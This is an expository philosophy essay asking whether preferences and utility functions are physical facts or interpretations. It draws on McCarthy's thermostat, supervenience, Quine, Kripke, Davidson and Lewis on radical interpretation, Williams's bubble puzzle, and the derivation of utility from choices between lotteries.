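# Whether preferences and utility functions are physical facts or interpretations

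## What it would mean for a preference to be a physical fact

A preference is a system's ranking of one possible outcome above another, where the system may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Economists and decision theorists often summarise a set of preferences in a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Ethics, economics and psychology all rely on these notions. A physicist could in principle describe a dog or a machine completely, listing its states, their causal relations and the laws they obey, without using any word for wanting, believing or meaning. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether that description would still settle what the dog or the machine wants, or whether the answer also depends on an interpreter's choices.

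The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one item against another, whereas "good" can describe an item by itself. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, so Ann can prefer tea to coffee even if tea is no better than coffee. Whether the evaluation must also be a mental state is disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without mentioning minds. The proposal was influential, but most economists did not adopt it. If preferring were only choosing, physics might seem able to determine preferences as easily as it determines movements, but someone would still have to specify which movements are choices and what the options are.

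### A thermostat in two vocabularies

A simple thermostat is a good test case because nothing about how it works is mysterious. It contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as the room warms, so the strip bends. When it bends far enough, it opens a contact and cuts the current that keeps the furnace burning. When the room cools, the strip straightens, the contact closes and the furnace starts again. With the dial at 20 degrees, the contact opens at 21 and closes at 19. Between those temperatures it stays as it was, so whether the furnace is burning at 20 depends on which limit the room crossed last. Even an account of this process down to the atoms of the strip would still be only about metal, current and heat.

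The thermostat can also be described as wanting the room at 20 degrees. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, developed this kind of description in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Starting from the same switching rule, he ascribed to the device three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He granted that nobody needs this description to understand thermostats, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he held that the ascription is legitimate because it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is also slightly useful, because thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the ascribed beliefs vary less between devices than the mechanisms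 do.

In terms of preference, the thermostat ranks a room at 20 degrees above a room at 15. One utility function for it assigns each temperature the negative of its distance from 20, so 20 gets 0, 19 gets −1 and 17 gets −3. Another uses the negative of the squared distance, which gives 0, −1 and −9. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are different. McCarthy's version has only two grades, OK and not OK, which could be written as 1 for temperatures between 19 and 21 and 0 for all others.

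The second vocabulary also brings in content, which is what a belief or desire is about. Philosophers usually class beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) breaks a report of such an attitude into a subject, an attitude and a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else might doubt or fear the same thing. The content of the thermostat's desire is that the room be at 20 degrees. The strip's curvature has a size and a direction, but whether it is about anything is a further question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) points out that the same control mechanism, with different devices attached, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the connection between a mechanism's physical state and its content is loose.

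### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who compares the two descriptions may conclude that preferences are not physical facts. That conclusion can mean any of three things:

- The vocabulary claim: fundamental physics has no words for preferring or wanting.
- The openness claim: the physical facts, taken all together, fail to settle which preferences a system has.
- The interest claim: whether an ascription of preferences is correct depends on the interests of whoever makes it.

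Fundamental physics has no word for preferences, but that shows very little. It has no word for tables either, and no molecule has a temperature, yet the motions of the molecules in a gas fix how hot the gas is. McCarthy described a series of such cases in computers. The electric fields and chemistry of a transistor give it its properties as a circuit element, transistors make up logic gates, gates make up a machine that obeys a set of instructions, and a programmer working in a higher-level language can ignore all of it. The programmer can work out what a program will do without thinking about the gates, whereas, according to McCarthy, a person's beliefs and goals are never enough to predict everything the person does. But this limit on prediction doesn't show that the underlying facts leave open what the person wants.

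Dennett illustrated the interest claim with two comparisons. To a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus, which is an internal matter of fact that observers can make good guesses about. To an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, and "it depends what you're interested in" is a reasonable reply. Dennett thought that no serious theorist held either view so baldly, and he wanted to keep something of both.

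A description can be more useful to some people than to others and still be true for all of them. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, because a valve was stuck. A plumber has more use for this way of talking than a metallurgist, but it could still be correct for both. The interest claim needs the stronger thesis that whether a description is correct depends on who is inquiring.

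### Supervenience

Philosophers use the term "supervenience" to describe how one kind of fact depends on another. Preferences supervene on physical facts if there can be no difference in preferences without some physical difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* puts the relation the other way round, so that sameness in the physical facts guarantees sameness in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the general idea with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. Her copy must share the original's shapes and colours, which therefore supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas, but it need not share the original's price or history. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he suggested that two events could not be alike in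 all physical respects but differ in some mental one.

A system's preferences may depend on its surroundings and history as well as its internal makeup. *Supervenience* (Bennett 2025) illustrates this kind of dependence with a dollar bill. The shapes on the bill depend only on the ink, but whether it is a real dollar also depends on who printed it and where, so a perfect copy can still be counterfeit. Similarly, suppose two control mechanisms are identical, but one is attached to a thermometer and a furnace and the other to a float and a pump. If the first wants warmth and the second wants a full tank, their preferences do not supervene on the mechanisms alone, though they may still supervene on the mechanisms together with their surroundings and history.

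The "can" in the definition also has weaker and stronger senses. Electrical and thermal conductivity in metals vary together because of a law of nature, and one can coherently suppose that the law had been different. Almost everyone, including dualists who hold that the mind is distinct from the body, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in this weaker, law-governed sense. The dispute is over whether the connection is necessary in a stronger sense than laws of nature are.

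Supervenience explains why the vocabulary claim entails neither of the others. In *Supervenience of the mental*, Loewer (1998) says the idea is attractive because it allows a property to depend on physical properties without being explicable in terms of them. The dependence need not be discoverable by reasoning alone, either. So if we can't translate "wants the room at 20 degrees" into talk of strips and currents, that is poor evidence that the strips and currents, with their surroundings, leave open whether the thermostat wants this. It is no evidence that the answer depends on anyone's interests. A room's temperature, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's interests just because people chose the Celsius scale used to report it.

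Supervenience is still a weak thesis, and accepting it does not rule out the openness claim or the interest claim. It can hold trivially. Bennett observes that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the sum cannot vary. By the same reasoning, if nothing could have preferences, preferences would supervene on everything. Supervenience can also hold when the correct ascription depends on an interpreter's interests, because interpreters are part of the physical world. If those interests depend on the interpreter's brain, the correct ascription will be the same in any two physically identical worlds.

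Supervenience requires only that physical duplicates match, and this is the weakness that matters most for preferences. Two physically identical thermostats could meet that requirement even if there were no definite answer to what either one wants. The openness claim could therefore be true in two ways. Physical duplicates might differ in their preferences, which would refute supervenience, or they might match in every respect while several incompatible ascriptions of preferences remained equally good.

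### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose a neighbour hears the furnace through the wall but never sees the dial. The sound may fit a setting of 20 or 22, and she could find out which by looking at the dial. This is underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't settle on one answer, though there may be one. In cases of indeterminacy, even all the facts together don't settle the matter, so there is no single answer to find.

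The thermostat's preference may also be indeterminate. We could say that it wants exactly 20 degrees and tolerates small errors, or that it is indifferent between all temperatures from 19 to 21. Both readings fit the switching rule. Opening the case doesn't decide between them, because the strip and contact inside only confirm that the circuit opens at one temperature and closes at another. The designer's notes might favour one reading, but it is disputed whether a designer's intentions bear on what a device wants.

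Theorists of preference draw a similar distinction about people whose rankings have gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some gaps can close in only one way, because the person already has a complete ranking that she could discover by reflecting more. Other gaps can close in several ways, and which ranking she will end up with is undetermined.

When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the usual ways of interpreting them don't yield a stable account of what they believe and want. A strong realist holds that such a person still has particular beliefs and desires that interpretation can't discover. Dennett held that there is no fact of the matter in such cases, and that when and why there is none is itself an objective question. The two sides can still agree about everything the person says and does.

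McCarthy proposed defining belief through criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change in reasonable ways as information comes in, make the system's behaviour look like a pursuit of its goals, and be no more numerous than the behaviour requires. The last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. McCarthy noted that such criteria cannot guarantee that exactly one set of ascriptions passes. He compared the situation to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. The comparison suggests that indeterminacy is rare except in very simple systems, such as a thermostat with three belief states.

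For complex systems such as people, McCarthy expected that no radically different interpretations would fit equally well, because otherwise we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs we ascribe to our acquaintances. But people might agree about their acquaintances because they share habits of interpretation, and their agreement would then be little evidence about whether other interpretations fit as well. McCarthy's fallback seems more robust. When several ascriptions are reasonably good, it ascribes to the system only what they all have in common. Applied to the interpretations of the thermostat as a heating control, this rule keeps the preference for 20 degrees over 15 and drops any preference between 20 and 20.5.

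### A standard for objective ascription

These distinctions allow a fairly strict standard. An ascription of preferences is objective if the facts about the world, rather than the interpreter's choices, settle which thing is the agent, what it wants and how strongly it wants it. Even for a thermostat, each of these takes some work to settle. The agent might be the strip and its contact, these plus the furnace, or a whole heating system like McCarthy's, with thermostats on two floors, a central controller and another thermostat for the water. What it wants might be 20 degrees, anything from 19 to 21, or, on a deflationary view, an open contact. The two distance-based utility functions also differ on how strongly it wants it. A room two degrees off is twice as bad as a room one degree off on one function, and four times as bad on the other.

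The standard permits rescaling, since doubling every number in a utility function changes nothing about the system, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the room as it was. It also leaves people free to choose whether to ask the question. Dennett made this point about the intentional stance, his name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He argued that anyone may take up the stance or decline it, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter. The standard also doesn't require the facts that settle a preference to be physical. If facts about conscious experience went beyond physics and fixed what a creature wants, its preferences would be objective without being physical facts. A system can also meet the standard in part, by having a definite ranking of outcomes but no definite strengths of preference.

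The main positions differ over which facts, if any, could settle whether someone has a given preference. Realists about inner states hold that to want something is to be in an internal state that has content and helps to cause behaviour. Interpretivists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides these two camps. An alien named Rudolfo, whose constitution is unknown, becomes a competent tax lawyer and a football fan, and the question is whether his conduct is enough to give him beliefs, regardless of what is inside his head. Instrumentalists regard talk of preferences as a tool for prediction that need not describe anything real. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist and that a mature science will not use the terms.

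The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys functional views, such as those of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, which identify a desire by its biological function of producing certain actions, even if it fails to produce them. Other views make conscious experience essential to desire. Galen Strawson argues that a state cannot be a desire for anything unless its owner is conscious, and that beings unable to act could still have desires if they could feel pleasure and displeasure.

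## The argument that wanting has content and content depends on interpretation

Biological function and conscious experience are two candidates for what makes an inner state a desire for one thing rather than another. Many philosophers doubt that any physical fact could do this by itself, and their doubt supports a short argument:

1. A preference ranks one outcome above another, so it has content.
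2. The physical facts alone do not fix the content of anything.
3. So the physical facts alone do not fix anyone's preferences.

What the argument establishes depends on what "alone" means in the second premise. It might mean only that nobody can infer contents from a list of physical facts without some principle that connects the two. That seems true, but on this reading the argument supports only the vocabulary claim. To support the openness claim, the premise has to mean that several incompatible assignments of content are equally correct even given all the physical facts.

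### Whether every preference has content

The premise that wanting has content is hard to deny. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, something has to distinguish this from preferring the left cup to the right one, even if her tea always stands on the left. Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, but that leaves open whether Ann chose the tea or the left cup. A person can feel restless without wanting anything in particular, but restlessness isn't a preference, because it doesn't rank any outcome above another.

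However, an interpreter can learn that someone has a preference before she knows its content. In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) described the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another. The interpreter might discover that a stranger would rather have the first of two sentences be true than the second, without knowing what either means. Davidson granted that this attitude is psychological and fairly complicated, so it doesn't give her a purely physical starting point. But it lets her work towards the content of the stranger's preferences without assuming it at the outset.

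### Quine and Kripke on what words mean

The best-known support for the second premise comes from arguments about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from scratch. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because any scene that contains one of these contains the others. To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, she must first translate the word for "same", and she can adjust that translation to suit any of the three readings. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything a speaker is disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*,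 the thesis implies that there is never a unique correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

Suppose the speaker is hunting. He may want a rabbit, some undetached rabbit parts or a stage of a rabbit's life, but the same dinner satisfies all three desires. The example leaves open how his desire divides into concepts, but it doesn't affect his ranking of outcomes. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, thought it hopeless to deny that the conditions under which whole sentences are true leave this much indeterminacy in what their parts mean. Quine believed that translations of whole sentences could diverge as well. The openness claim about preferences needs a case where whole sentences diverge, which the rabbit example doesn't provide.

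In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both rules. She might reply that she was disposed all along to answer 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for her to take in, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If her dispositions determined which rule she meant, her regular mistakes would count as correct answers.

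Both halves of this response apply to desires. A miser seems to want more money rather than less, but perhaps he wants more only up to some sum too large for him to grasp, and less beyond it. His dispositions fit both rankings, since the rankings differ only over outcomes he can't consider. The point about mistakes is more troubling. If a man regularly takes salt for sugar in a dim kitchen, he is disposed to put salt in his coffee, but he doesn't want salty coffee. To separate his aims from his errors, an interpreter needs a standard that a list of his dispositions doesn't contain.

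These arguments still don't apply to every preference, since animals without language, such as dogs, have preferences too. The philosopher Robbie Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, notes that the arguments mostly concern the content of language, and extend to the content of thought only with strong assumptions about how the two are related.

### Davidson's method

Davidson asked how an interpreter could discover a speaker's beliefs and meanings without knowing either in advance. In his 1973 paper, also called *Radical Interpretation*, the evidence consists of the sentences the speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. Whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. If he holds a sentence true when it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or he may have mistaken the rain for snow and the sentence may mean that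 it is snowing.

Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady for as long as possible. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. It lets her treat the circumstances in which the speaker assents to a sentence as evidence of what the sentence means. Once she has a working theory of his language, she can attribute particular errors to him. The theory also has to derive the meanings of infinitely many sentences from a finite stock of parts, so she can't fit each sentence to its circumstances separately.

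A 1980 essay in Davidson's collection adds desire. Choices also depend on two unknowns, how much a person values each possible result and how likely he thinks it is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to separate these using only simple preferences between gambles. But his method assumes that we know what the gambles are about, which we usually learn by understanding what people say. Davidson therefore combined the problem of explaining choices with the problem of interpreting speech. The interpreter starts with the speaker's preferences about which sentences are true, without yet knowing what the sentences mean. If these preferences form a rich enough pattern, she can work out how probable and how desirable he takes each sentence to be, and then use these numbers to interpret the sentences.

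The interpreter relies on standards of rationality at each stage. She assumes that the speaker's beliefs are consistent, at least up to a point, and that he agrees with her more about general regularities than about single cases, and more about what anyone can see than about what is hidden. Davidson thought that mental facts supervene on physical facts, but that mental concepts can't be defined in physical terms. His method therefore supports the vocabulary claim, but it doesn't show that the physical facts leave a person's preferences undetermined.

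### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis started from more basic facts, namely all the physical facts about a man named Karl. These include his movements and the forces he exerts, the light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and how he would have behaved had things gone differently. The interpreter has to derive three things from these facts: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences.

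Behaviour, for Lewis, meant raw movement. That Karl's fingers follow certain paths is behaviour in this sense, but that he signs a cheque is not, because signing already involves an intention. Six principles connect the physical facts with the rest:

- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place, given the evidence and training he has had.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each thing he does should have the highest expected utility among his alternatives.
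- Truthfulness: he and his usual conversation partners should have the attitudes of people who try to speak truly in a shared language.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences should follow from finite and reasonably simple rules.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes.
- The triangle principle: his attitudes should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

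Lewis preferred to apply rationalisation and charity first, settling Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, and only then to work out what Karl's words mean. He doubted a method based on Davidson's because it relied too heavily on speech as evidence of belief. But the order mattered little to him, because he was asking how one set of facts determines another, not describing a procedure that anyone could follow. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he also conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being.

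Lewis assumed that Karl's attitudes supervene on the physical facts, but he knew that this left open how much those facts determine. He accepted that indeterminacy arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises do equally well, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He refused to accept that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis himself called this a statement of faith, and it makes his position hard to refute, because he can respond to any counterexample by looking for another constraint.

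### Perverse interpretations

If an interpretation only has to fit a person's behaviour, it can be very strange. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. He may want to stay dry and believe that his chance of doing so is 90% with an umbrella and 20% without one. Or he may want to get wet and believe that those are his chances of getting wet. In both cases, if the outcome he wants has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 and leaving it has 0.2, so taking it is the rational choice.

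Charity excludes the second interpretation because Karl has seen umbrellas keep people dry, and nobody with his evidence and our habits of reasoning would conclude that they make people wet. The example suggests that what Karl wants depends much more on charity than on fit with his behaviour.

Williams develops a harder case, which Lewis sketched in 1984. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so that he can catch them. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. On the rival interpretation, he thinks things behave normally only within a bubble of a few hundred miles around him. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and he doesn't care what happens in normal worlds. On both interpretations, he has a reason to hit the seesaw.

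Williams calls this the bubble puzzle, and he shows that it covers everything Karl might do. Sort all possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell if they agree about everything Karl could perceive and everything he could directly do. A normal world then shares a cell with its bubble twin, which is the same near Karl and different further away. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the value of an act A is

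v(A) = Σ p(w | A) v(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, p(w | A) is the probability Karl gives to w if he performs A, and v(w) is how much he values w. If an interpreter swaps both the probabilities and the values of two worlds in the same cell, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. New evidence doesn't help, because whatever rules out one of the two worlds also rules out its twin.

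A numerical example adapted from Williams shows the swap. Karl can announce a progressive tax or say nothing, and the world outside his bubble may be the same as the inside or full of hellfire. Each entry gives a probability followed by a value.

| World | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, Karl announces | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 |
| Hellfire outside, Karl says nothing | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
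| Uniform world, Karl announces | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 |
| Uniform world, Karl says nothing | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

Under Jeffrey's formula, announcing is worth 7.8 on both interpretations. But Lewis rejected Jeffrey's theory in favour of causal decision theory, which weights each background condition by how likely Karl thinks it is, regardless of what he does. Hellfire beyond the bubble is a background condition because Karl's announcement can't cause it. Its probability is 0.02 before the swap, which again makes announcing worth 7.8, and 0.5 after the swap, which makes announcing worth −45. Announcing still beats saying nothing, which is now worth −50, but there is no longer a guarantee that every choice stays the same after the swap, so Lewis's sketch fails under the decision theory he accepted.

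Williams repairs the puzzle by swapping whole background conditions. If the interpreter gives each hellfire world the probability and value of the matching uniform world, and vice versa, the values of Karl's acts stay the same on the causal theory too. Under this interpretation, Karl is nearly certain of hellfire and quite content with it.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl perceives only patterns of colour and directly controls only his own efforts, the bubble is no bigger than Karl, but if he perceives the stars themselves, it extends a long way. Williams gives the interpreter more information than Lewis did, since he assumes the interpreter already knows the contents of Karl's perceptions and choices. So even an interpreter who knew that Karl was choosing to hit a seesaw, not just that his arm was moving, couldn't tell from Karl's choices and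 evidence which kind of world he wants to be rich in.

If we take our own beliefs as given, charity seems to rule out the bubble interpretation, just as it ruled out the perverse reading of the umbrella. We have evidence much like Karl's, and we don't conclude that the world changes a few hundred miles away. But we need interpreting too. If an interpreter applies the same swap to everyone, Karl still resembles us, and we are all bubble believers. Requiring only that people be alike therefore doesn't determine which of the two psychologies they share.

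### Natural properties as a constraint

Lewis's solution was to add a constraint that doesn't depend on the interpreter. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, and he held that this ranking belongs to the world. As Williams explains the idea, a property is more natural the closer its definition lies to the properties of microphysics, and contents built from natural properties are more eligible to be the contents of thoughts. Lewis himself applied this to desires. Other things equal, an interpreter should credit someone with a basic desire for long life rather than a basic desire to live long unless he was born on a Monday and, in that case, to live for an even number of weeks.

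This idea faces several objections. It works best for words, where an interpreter can match each predicate with a property and compare the results. Williams thinks it is much harder to extend to thoughts unless thoughts also have word-like parts. People also want many things that are far from microphysics, such as money, marriage and a fair trial, so naturalness can only be one consideration among several. If nothing fixes its weight against charity, Lewis's indeterminacy of compromise returns. It is also unclear whether bubble worlds are unnatural enough to be excluded. In one of Williams's versions there is nothing outside the bubble, and empty space is easy to describe in physical terms. Williams has some sympathy for Lewis's strategy but thinks philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to make it work.

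An agent's internal states might provide another constraint on interpretation. Lewis allowed his interpreter every fact about Karl's brain, yet the principles that settle Karl's desires refer only to his behaviour, evidence and training. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. A chatbot that only exchanges text has very limited contact with the world. If it reliably gives useful answers, it may want its users to get what they need, or it may want only to produce the kind of text that would help a user if there were one. Its dispositions don't distinguish these desires when both call for the same text. Its internal states might, but only if something fixes what they represent. Theories of representation differ over whether that is information, causation,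 structure or function.

### What would make one set of constraints correct

The main reply accepts that content depends on interpretation but denies that this makes content less objective. If one set of constraints is correct and leaves a single solution, an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts would reach a particular answer about what Karl wants, whatever her own interests were. She need not exist, and Lewis introduced such a "mighty knower" only to dramatise the question of how some facts determine others. If the reply succeeds, the second premise is false on the reading that matters, and philosophers' describing content in terms of interpretation does not support the interest claim.

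The argument then depends on what makes one set of constraints correct. Lewis answered that the constraints come from the common-sense theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning. On this view, asking whether Karl's desires obey them would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the meaning of "desire" is itself a fact about content. If interpretation fixes content, it also fixes that meaning, so basing the constraints on it would be circular. Lewis saw this difficulty and declined to claim that his principles were true by definition, because whether any statement is true by definition is part of the problem of radical interpretation. He claimed only that they are very firmly built into our shared beliefs.

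Marcia Cavell, introducing Davidson's essays, argues that interpreters' reliance on their own values doesn't make interpretation subjective. It would do so only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like. Since we have none, she says, the best interpretation is as objective as anything in this area could be. This answers a sceptic who thinks that a person's true desires lie hidden behind every interpretation. It helps less when two competent interpreters with different values reach different results, each the best by that interpreter's standards. Davidson admitted that people don't agree on standards of rationality beyond logic and decision theory, and that we can't compare our standards with other people's without using our own. He thought that this problem doesn't arise in sciences that study something other than minds.

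A third possibility is that there are facts, independent of anyone's opinion, about what it is reasonable to believe and want. In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, a review of Williams's later book, Pautz gives a first approximation of the book's theory, on which the correct beliefs and desires to assign to an agent are those that best rationalise her dispositions to act, given her perceptual evidence. If "best" refers to objective standards of reason, interpreters don't choose those standards, and bubble belief could be unreasonable even if everybody held it. Preferences would then be objective, but they would depend partly on facts about reasons, which a physical description doesn't contain unless reasons turn out to be physical.

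### The comparison with scales of measurement

Davidson accepted that several interpretations would fit all the evidence. He thought this was no more troubling than being able to weigh things in either grams or ounces.

The comparison with measurement fits the rescaling of a utility function very well. Meaning and belief can also trade off in this way. If a man calls whales "fish", one interpreter may say that he believes whales are fish, and another that he uses "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea. If each adjusts the rest of her theory to match, they may still agree about everything he thinks whales are like. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* extends the comparison and concludes that indeterminacy of reference and indeterminacy of truth both have equivalents in the theory of measurement.

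The thermometer comparison fails for the bubble puzzle because the two interpretations of Karl, unlike the two thermometer readings, are not equivalent. A fixed formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and anyone who knows it can see that the readings give the same temperature. The interpretations of Karl use the same words with the same meanings, but they differ on which outcomes would satisfy him. If someone makes Karl rich in a normal world, he gets what he wants on one interpretation and something he doesn't care about on the other.

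George (2004), in *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents*, quotes a remark of Davidson's that suggests a better test. Davidson wrote that once we have given up the myth of meanings, we can find the facts of the matter by asking what is invariant. Every swap that Jeffrey's theory permits preserves how likely and how valuable Karl takes each cell to be. The swaps therefore preserve his preference for hitting the seesaw over leaving it alone and his preference for having the notes in his hands. But they don't preserve his preferences about anything beyond his own perceptions and actions, such as a wish that his grandchildren do well after his death.

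## How a utility function is derived from choices, and what the derivation shows

Decision theorists apply a similar test of invariance to utility. They prove a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks her options exactly as someone maximising expected utility would. The theorem also shows that a family of number assignments fits those preferences equally well, and decision theorists treat as meaningful only what all the assignments share.

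Before economists derived utility from choices, most of them assumed that people pursue pleasure and derived preferences from quantities of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should limit themselves to how people rank outcomes. But a ranking can't show whether Ann's preference for tea over coffee is strong or slight. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern recovered some of this information in 1944 by also considering how people rank gambles.

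### Calibrating an outcome against a gamble

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, the agent ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Her ranking has to obey four axioms, which textbooks usually state roughly as follows:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
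- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, she is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

Suppose Ann ranks tea first, then coffee, then juice, then water. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, so we can give tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the coffee when p is close to 0. By the continuity axiom, she is indifferent at some probability in between. If this is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7, because it must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. Suppose the same procedure gives juice a utility of 0.4.

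We can use these numbers to predict a choice Ann hasn't made yet. A coin toss between tea and juice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so she should be indifferent between the toss and getting coffee for certain. This follows from independence, which allows us to replace the juice with the lottery she likes equally, a 40% chance of tea and a 60% chance of water. Her total chance of tea is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and she otherwise gets water, which is the lottery she already matched with coffee.

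The utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that we can change them only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. If we multiply by 10 and add 5, tea gets 15, coffee 12, juice 9 and water 5, and the coin toss still equals coffee. Squaring the original numbers also keeps the drinks in order, but it gives coffee 0.49 and the coin toss 0.58, which would wrongly imply that Ann prefers the coin toss. Ann's choices therefore determine the ratios of differences between utilities, but not the zero point or the unit. On every permitted scale, the difference between tea and coffee is three-sevenths of the difference between coffee and water.

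In principle, we could use this method to decide between the two distance-based utility functions for the thermostat. If its utility falls in proportion to the distance from 20 degrees, a room at 19 is exactly as good as a lottery with a one-third chance of 17 and a two-thirds chance of 20. If its utility falls with the square of the distance, the room at 19 is better, with a utility of −1 compared with an expected utility of −3 for the lottery. But a thermostat never chooses between lotteries, so we can't learn from its behavior which function is right.

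Even for people, it is debatable whether these ratios measure how strongly someone wants something. Ann might expect to enjoy coffee only half as much as tea, and still demand a 70% chance of tea before giving up a guaranteed coffee, because she dislikes taking risks. Her utilities combine how much she expects to enjoy each drink with how she feels about risk, and her choices between lotteries don't separate the two.

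People also break the axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most (82%) chose the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. Now 83% chose the chance of 2,500. Independence rules out this combination of choices, because removing something that both options share should make no difference. Someone who chooses this way still has preferences, but no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents them.

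### Deriving probabilities as well

Ann knew the chances in her lotteries, but people usually have to estimate how likely things are. Ramsey's method of 1926, which Davidson later built on, deals with this case. Ramsey began with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as "the coin will land heads". Suppose Ann prefers tea to water, but is indifferent between a bet that gives her tea on heads and water on tails and a bet that gives her the reverse. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could use this probability of one half to find outcomes halfway in value between others, and so build a scale of utilities.

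He can then use the scale to work out her other probabilities. If Ann is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a bet that gives her tea if her train is late and water if it isn't, she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the train will be late.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general derivation in 1954. He treated an act as a function from possible states of the world to consequences. If someone would rather bet on rain than on a rail strike for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. Savage's axioms about preferences between acts imply a single probability function and utilities that are unique up to positive affine transformation.

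*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes two problems that decision theorists tend to confuse. One is to justify claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like, and the other is to measure how strongly people believe and desire things. The second is the one that matters for whether preferences are objective. Both derivations yield measurements only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in whichever state she receives it.

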